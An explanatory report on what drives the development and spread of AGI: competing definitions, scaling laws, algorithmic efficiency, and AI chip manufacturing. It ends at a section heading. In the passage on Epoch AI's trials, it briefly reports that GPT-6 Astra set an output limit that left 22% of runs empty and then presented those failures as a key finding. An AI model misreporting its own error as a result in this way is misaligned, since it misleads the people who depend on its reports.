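# What drives the development and worldwide spread of artificial general intelligence

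## What counts as AGI, and what is a structural driver?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The word "general" separates it from narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes how, within a decade, AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Several large trends, called structural drivers, have pushed in that direction: computing hardware gets cheaper, companies spend more on it each year, researchers learn to do more with the same hardware, and digital networks carry the results to users around the world.

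### Models, training and inference

Developers build today's candidates for AGI around large language models. Such a model is a program with a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights by giving the model text, comparing its guess at the next word with the actual word, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated across an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

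Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer each question. Training is mostly an up-front cost, while inference costs something with every use. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Extra computing during inference can also improve the answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference-time scaling, in which the model generates intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The report found especially large gains on complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science.

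Both stages require arithmetic. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of work, and FLOP per second measure speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 more than 3,000 years. Developers therefore split the work across many thousands of chips. Computing work or capacity is usually called "compute".

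A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023. In late 2026, the term applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of these models on servers they control and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

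### The best models in December 2026

The strongest models now do some work that only a few human specialists could do but still fail at some ordinary chores, a profile researchers call "jagged". Anthropic reports that before its release in November, Fable 5.2 put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, solved two open problems in black-hole physics and designed three working electronic devices. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026. AI systems proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force, can break down in finite time. They also found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Models do less well at open-ended office work. *How good are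 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Models do even worse at physical work. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November test in which nine models steered a simulated humanoid robot. All nine earned full marks for crossing a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine.

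### Competing definitions

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel in about 2007, though *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a definition by Mark Gubrud from 1997. Goertzel belonged to a small community that wanted to build thinking machines when most of the field had given up on the idea. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that business leaders later took over the term and its meaning shifted.

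Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Morris proposed a widely used scheme in 2023 that rates a system by its breadth (narrow or general) and its performance. Todd describes a "competent AGI" as one that performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The word "skilled" raises the bar a good deal, since employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random. Genewein and colleagues adopt the same level but describe it more loosely, as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Even so, they judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", without attaching a score to that judgement. Part of the difficulty is treating generality as a yes-or-no property. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose critique *Defining AI Agents* summarises, proposed five levels of it instead.

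*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological theory to make AGI measurable. It requires an AGI to have at least the same breadth of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and to be at least as good at each. Following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human ability tests, it divides intelligence into ten abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability contributes at most 10 percentage points, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the capacity to retain new information from recent experience. Because each ability is capped at 10 points, the theorems AI has proved since then cannot raise the mathematics score, and a model that retains nothing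 new cannot score above 90%.

OpenAI uses an economic definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether current models meet it depends largely on whether "work" includes manual labour. If it does, the laundry result is close to decisive. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) limits its definition to economically useful cognitive work, and Epoch AI's trials are better evidence for that version. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models in October against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. In Hong's later tests,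 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also fell short of the employee standard, although they lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small organisation, so its tasks cover little of the economy. But these models ought to do well at desk research on AI, so their failure there is fairly strong evidence that they do not yet outperform people at most work.

By other definitions, current AI is AGI or close to it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the bar at the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The gaps Mollick found were mainly in taste and judgement. When asked to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable produced a site that had no major errors but was joyless, and it did not identify the problem until Mollick complained.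 In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality is independent of level of intelligence. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, so on this view AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading.

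This disagreement became public in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human baseline. The gap between the two scores raises the question of whether the candidate for AGI is the model alone or the model with the software around it, which most definitions don't address. Live Science's *OpenAI claims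 we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said a perfect score would not prove AGI because closed puzzles leave out much of the complexity of the real world.

People in this dispute mostly agree about what the models do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in 2023, when a research team said it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, and critics largely accepted the observations but rejected the label. More evidence of capability will not settle this kind of argument. The trends behind AI do not depend on where the threshold for AGI is set, since they raise capability both below and above it.

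### What makes a driver structural

A structural driver is a trend or incentive that pushes AI forward without depending on any single person, firm or state. The falling price of computing is the clearest example. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.5 per year over six decades. The trend continued as leading chip companies rose and fell and generations of engineers retired. Any laboratory that buys chips benefits, and its purchases help pay for the next generation of chips. If one AI company closed, its rivals would buy the hardware it had planned to use.

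Unlike a trend, a single discovery has authors and a date. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, in 2017, but it might have come some years later. A single decision has a narrower effect still. If OpenAI had held back GPT-6 Astra, one product would have reached the market later. Research as a whole, though, is more like a trend than its famous discoveries suggest. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance largely to the accumulation of many incremental changes, and much less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

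All of these trends still depend on people's choices, some on fewer choices than others. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times per year, but only for a decade, and a handful of company boards and their lenders could slow it. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, attributes even more influence to a single firm. In remarks that Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success drew money into language models and away from other approaches. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without that success, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the view that language models are a dead end. But Chollet has a point about the direction of research. Cheap computing and abundant capital explain the speed of AI progress better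 than they explain the focus on language models, and neither makes the outcome inevitable.

### From inventing ideas to scaling inputs

Engineers noticed the hardware trend long before anyone tied it to AGI. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, is an observation about an industry, though chip companies also used it as a timetable.

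The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the observation into a general theory of technology. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each generation of tools helps people build the next, so progress compounds. Kurzweil traced the growth of computing per dollar back through vacuum tubes and relays to mechanical calculators, which suggested that the trend could outlive any one technology. He predicted that it would lead to machine intelligence beyond the human level. The extrapolation is the weakest part of his argument, because growth in finite systems usually meets resistance and levels off in an S-shaped curve, as Genewein and colleagues note. Nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI.

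Moore and Kurzweil explained why computing would become abundant. In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), explained why that abundance would matter so much to AI. Sutton reviewed seventy years of research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into a program, which helped for a while. Then a general method based on search or learning overtook it because that method could use more computation. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted their own insights to win.

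When progress depends on scale, a company can raise money and order chips instead of waiting for a new idea. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, gave investors a reason to expect a return. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute developers use for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade.

People still use Sutton's argument. In November 2026, Alex Albert of Anthropic wrote, "Robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", in a post quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2, a general model, had just beaten most specialized robot-control systems on a simulated two-arm test. The untouched laundry suggests that general methods still have progress to make in robotics.

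### Two kinds of diffusion

The diffusion of AI can mean the spread of its use or the spread of the ability to build it. Use spreads when people and firms take up finished models, which may require only a phone and an internet connection. The ability to build AI spreads when more organisations can train competitive models themselves, which takes chips, electricity, capital and scarce specialists. A region can be much closer to the frontier in use than in building. Negele and colleagues found in 2025 that European adoption was probably only somewhat behind that of the United States, yet Europe hosted about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and its AI companies trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models fall between the two kinds of diffusion, because someone who downloads one can run and modify it without being able to train its successor.

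The drivers and the two kinds of diffusion form a loop. Developers buy chips and data centres, and combine this compute with data and better algorithms to train more capable models. These models attract users, and the next round of spending is funded by their payments and by investors who hope for more revenue. As use spreads, it affects jobs, security and the balance of power between states, and governments respond, often late, with rules and subsidies. Their policies on chips, data and models then change the supply of inputs for training later models.

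## How does more computing make AI more capable?

Before paying for a larger training run, developers can estimate how much it will reduce a model's error by using a scaling law fitted to the results of many smaller runs. OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind revised them in 2022. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters, and used the results to plan a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Their formula is now called the Chinchilla scaling law.

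### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers call the error in question the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. The formula is:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, while the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute needed is roughly 6 × N × D. With a fixed amount of compute,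 a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan's team had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Hoffmann's team found that developers should increase model size and the amount of text at the same rate.

The constants published in 2022 were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original plots and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded an exponent too coarsely. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The original constants implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team chose for Chinchilla.

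Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. To use ten times more compute at the same ratio, a developer multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The corrected formula then gives:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
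| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Ten times more compute lowers the total loss by less than 3%, but it removes a third of the part of the loss that can be removed. The next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left. Halving the removable part takes about 50 times more compute. The balance between model size and training data also matters, since even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of at least 1.892.

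The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the formula, which is only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a rival on several sets of training runs. On one set, the rival's error was about half the formula's within the range of the data and a third of it when extrapolating model size, but hardly smaller at the farthest extrapolation. The general pattern of steady but shrinking returns holds whichever formula is better.

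### From lower loss to better skills

A fall in loss from 1.974 to 1.921 means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Loss is an average over all tokens, from commas and stock phrases to the one digit that determines whether a calculation is correct. A small change in the average can therefore accompany a large change, or none, on the few tokens that require real reasoning. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so a loss on one dataset is a poor guide to a loss on another.

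Benchmark scores do not rise in a straight line with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a model gains one unit of capability and the curve has a slope of 1. Its score might rise from 2% to 5% on a benchmark that is far too hard for it, from 38% to 62% on a well-matched one, and from 95% to 98% on an easy one. The same gain could therefore be mistaken for stalled progress on the hard benchmark, a sudden advance on the well-matched one, or the end of progress on the easy one.

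Ho and colleagues (2025) found that underlying capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute within families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same methods at several sizes. Their average estimate is that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-5 was 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.

Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do software tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that the time horizon in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families rose as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times more compute made it about 2.8 times longer. The increase showed signs of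 levelling off among the largest models, but these signs weakened once the researchers accounted for how compute was split between model size and the amount of training text.

So the same tenfold increase can look like a 3% gain or a near-tripling, and neither is the "true" improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

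### Reasoning longer at inference

Inference-time scaling, the other way to use more compute, works because each token a model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. The model can therefore store intermediate results, try an approach, and start again after detecting a mistake. A model that must answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token of its answer.

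Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. A model of Chinchilla's size would need about 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer and a hundred times as much, 7 × 10^15, for 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Each question answered with that much reasoning would require the extra computation again.

A model also has to learn to use the extra tokens well. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, learned this through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve linking scores to pre-training compute, the compute used for the initial stage of text prediction, to estimate how much an ordinary model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it would need about nine times as much as GPT-4o, o1's non-reasoning counterpart, had used. This comparison leaves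 out the compute o1 uses to produce its longer answers.

The effect also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the S-shaped method to results from many benchmarks. Because the same models are tested on several benchmarks, the fit can place an old, easy test and a new, hard one on a single scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

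Longer reasoning is probably not the only cause of the difference. The line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the comparison is partly between two periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. It found a speed-up in three of four measures, all three concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

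Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the pace of progress nearly doubled from about April 2024, some months before o1 was released. The exact date deserves little weight, because their detection method gave false alarms in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. The evidence that reasoning models brought a large gain is good for subjects where answers can be checked, but much thinner for other kinds of work.

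Long reasoning has become affordable because inference is now much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the chips grew only 2.6-fold.

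### Training compute and effective compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better processors. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 900 times as much as Chinchilla's.

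This figure counts only physical operations, but better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware. A training method that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying the yearly gains in compute per dollar and in hardware investment by a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency:

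1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, and stress that each factor is uncertain.

The 11-fold and 5-fold yearly growth estimates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI's 5-fold figure tracks the computing used in the largest individual training runs and excludes better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues' 11-fold figure estimates growth in what the industry's total hardware purchases can accomplish, including gains from better algorithms. Without those gains, their figure falls to 3.75. The largest runs have grown somewhat faster because developers can put more of their chips into a single run and keep it going for longer. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the effective compute of those runs would grow about 15-fold a year.

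Hardware growth may also have slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that already includes improvements in the chips. Replacing 3.75 with 2.5 would lower the total to 7.5. However, the least certain factor is the 3 for algorithms.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers cannot measure algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from models that differ in size, data, training method and date all at once. They have used quite different methods to do this.

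Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with their scores on standard text-prediction tests. They added a time factor to the Chinchilla formula, so that a parameter or token counts for more in a later year, and estimated how quickly that factor grew. Their estimate covers pre-training only.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. If it is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.454, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of roughly 3.5. The calculation depends on the exponent, which comes from only two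 model families.

Ho and colleagues (2025) did something similar with benchmark capability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, measured the compute each innovation saved, and extrapolated the savings to larger models. In a separate post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at a public contest to train a small language model quickly, holding data and model size fixed.

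Anson Ho reviewed most of this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gave a personal best guess for all training, including the later stages and better data. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

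| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data and size | 1.6× | |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, reconstructed from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
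| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, including data; a judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they count as an algorithm. The lower ones largely leave out better training data and later training stages such as reinforcement learning, which may have contributed most in recent years. Ho's essay argues that data explains a large share of the gains, since developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often AI-written text. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can make the gains look even larger. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first, so this kind of saving is more relevant to catching up with the best models than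 to surpassing them.

The choice of target also matters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, but every 0.7 months at 88%. Because there are few models near the frontier, a single pair can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 arrived about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

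Historical comparisons may also be biased because they assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, whereas a company may decide how much compute to use after seeing how well its algorithms work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can push the estimates either way. In a rough first calculation, Whitfill finds that the 2024 study could overstate the growth rate ninefold, which would reduce a yearly factor of 2.8 to about 1.12, but he warns that other differences between the datasets could explain the gap. His later estimate with Snodin and Becker was still 3.5, even though it avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute within model families that share the same algorithms.

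A factor of 3 is therefore a reasonable but rather cautious choice for calculating effective compute. Genewein and colleagues' total would be a factor of about 8 a year if they used 2.1 instead, and nearly 40 if they used Ho's 10.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Multiplying the three factors assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute changes. Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to doubt this, with experiments comparing transformers to the LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale because its loss fell faster as compute increased.

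Most other innovations did not save more computing as scale increased. Newer versions of components inside the transformer each saved less than a factor of two at every scale tested, and combining improvements saved less than the product of their separate gains. The other exception was the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on model size and data, because the old advice becomes more wasteful as budgets grow.

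Extrapolation to the scale of computing used in 2023 suggests that these changes together made training 3,360 times more efficient than in 2012. The two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. For a developer still using only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be just 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress comes from a few old discoveries that bring larger gains as companies buy more chips.

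The measured efficiency gain depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but it gains nothing beyond a one-time doubling when compared with slightly simpler transformers. The 63% figure is of little practical use to people building frontier models today, because they wouldn't otherwise use an LSTM.

This objection is serious, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. They did not test data quality or reinforcement learning. Better tuning could also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, although the main conclusion held under moderate changes in the estimated slopes. The historical data are also inconclusive. Ho and colleagues (2024) tried versions of their model in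 which the benefits of scale changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as the version they chose.

More recently, capability has sometimes risen without a larger training run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored about 12 points higher on the capability index. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, using a smaller model. Such improvements need less pre-training compute, but they still use compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers.

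Researchers also need compute to find new algorithms. Some ideas work on a small model but fail on a large one, or the reverse, so researchers have to test them in large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the biggest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Whitfill and colleagues build this need for compute into their forecasts. In their main model, halving compute growth also halves growth in task length. When they also count human researchers as an input, that growth falls by about 45%. The size of the effect follows from assumptions about how research works, so it is not independent proof that compute is the bottleneck.

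If investment in hardware stopped growing, simply multiplying the gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms would still give 4.5-fold annual growth in effective compute. If algorithms also improved only as fast as they did for the small developer Gundlach and colleagues describe, effective compute would about double each year. Gains like GPT-5's suggest that growth would not slow quite that much.

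## What makes AI chips better, and what limits their supply?

Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of past growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training and 27% from better chips, as cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Better chips account for the smallest share, but they also make each operation cheaper, which helps developers pay for more chips.

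An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts roughly 20 million shipped by the end of 2025, about half designed by Nvidia. It estimates that a single chip's performance has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Engineers have increased performance by shrinking transistors, using numbers with fewer bits, and joining several pieces of silicon into one chip. Faster memory and faster links between chips let users get more of that performance.

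### Smaller transistors

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a processor does arithmetic by passing signals through billions of them. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more arithmetic units on the same area of silicon, and each switch uses less energy.

Chipmakers print transistors with light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the light-sensitive coating of a silicon disc, called a wafer. Chemicals then cut the pattern into the material beneath, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the older generation. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines.

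The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a node and gives it a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm", which no longer corresponds to the size of any particular part. New nodes now bring modest gains. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, a full node raises transistor density by 15% to 20% every three years, compared with about 180% at the pace Moore described in 1975. The same article also reports a fourfold rise between N7 and the planned A14, two nodes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Those nodes are about a decade apart, so the rise is roughly 50% every three years. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are far below Moore's pace.

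### Shorter numbers and larger packages

A chip can do more arithmetic with the same transistors if it uses less precise numbers. Early AI chips typically stored each number in 32 bits, while current ones often use 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 to 4 makes it about eight times faster. Neural networks tolerate the rounding because each result is the sum of many small products, and the errors partly cancel.

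Epoch AI finds that chip performance on 16-bit numbers has grown 36% a year. If that trend is comparable with the overall growth of 60% a year, about a third of the growth came from shorter numbers and from circuits designed to multiply the grids of numbers that neural networks use. Shorter numbers cannot contribute much more, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

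Designers can also use more silicon. A standard lithography machine prints an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one step, which is called the reticle limit. Manufacturers build larger processors by joining several pieces of silicon, called dies, through advanced packaging. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, next to stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This wiring is much denser than conventional packaging allows. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which went on sale in late 2024, joins two large logic dies with eight memory stacks.

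TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans to reach 14 times in 2028, an area slightly larger than a compact disc. By 2029, it expects the largest packages to hold 48 times as many computing transistors as a high-end package from 2024. A factor of 4 comes from smaller transistors and a factor of 12 from using 24 logic dies instead of 2. This comparison overstates the gain a little because it assumes the 2024 package uses the old N7 node, which Nvidia had already moved on from. A package with twelve times as many dies also costs more and needs more power and cooling, so larger packages improve performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

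### Memory and links between chips

Fast arithmetic is of little use if a chip's memory can't supply data quickly enough. Suppose a single H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, and stores each parameter in one byte. To generate a token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes from memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

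Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But the model keeps a store of intermediate results for each conversation, which the chip must reread for every new token and usually cannot share between users. This store is very large for an AI agent that has read dozens of files.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the delay in moving data between memory and the processor. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, so thousands of short wires can carry data at once. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

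The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across many. These chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token, and slow links delay the whole group. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system connects 72 chips through a fast network. Nvidia reports that the system can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200 while meeting a set response speed. This is the manufacturer's best result on one model, and the links account for only part of the gain because the newer chips also have better arithmetic and memory.

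Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Memory and links between chips explain the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the agent measure as taking account of both, as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates separately that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped, the rate at which they can read from HBM, has grown between 4.0- and 4.5-fold a year. That is close to the growth in agent capacity, so memory is probably the main reason for the difference. The match is only suggestive, because the agent figure covers a single year and the bandwidth figure is a fitted trend. Training gains less from faster memory because it processes many tokens together and uses each weight many times after reading it.

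### What a dollar buys

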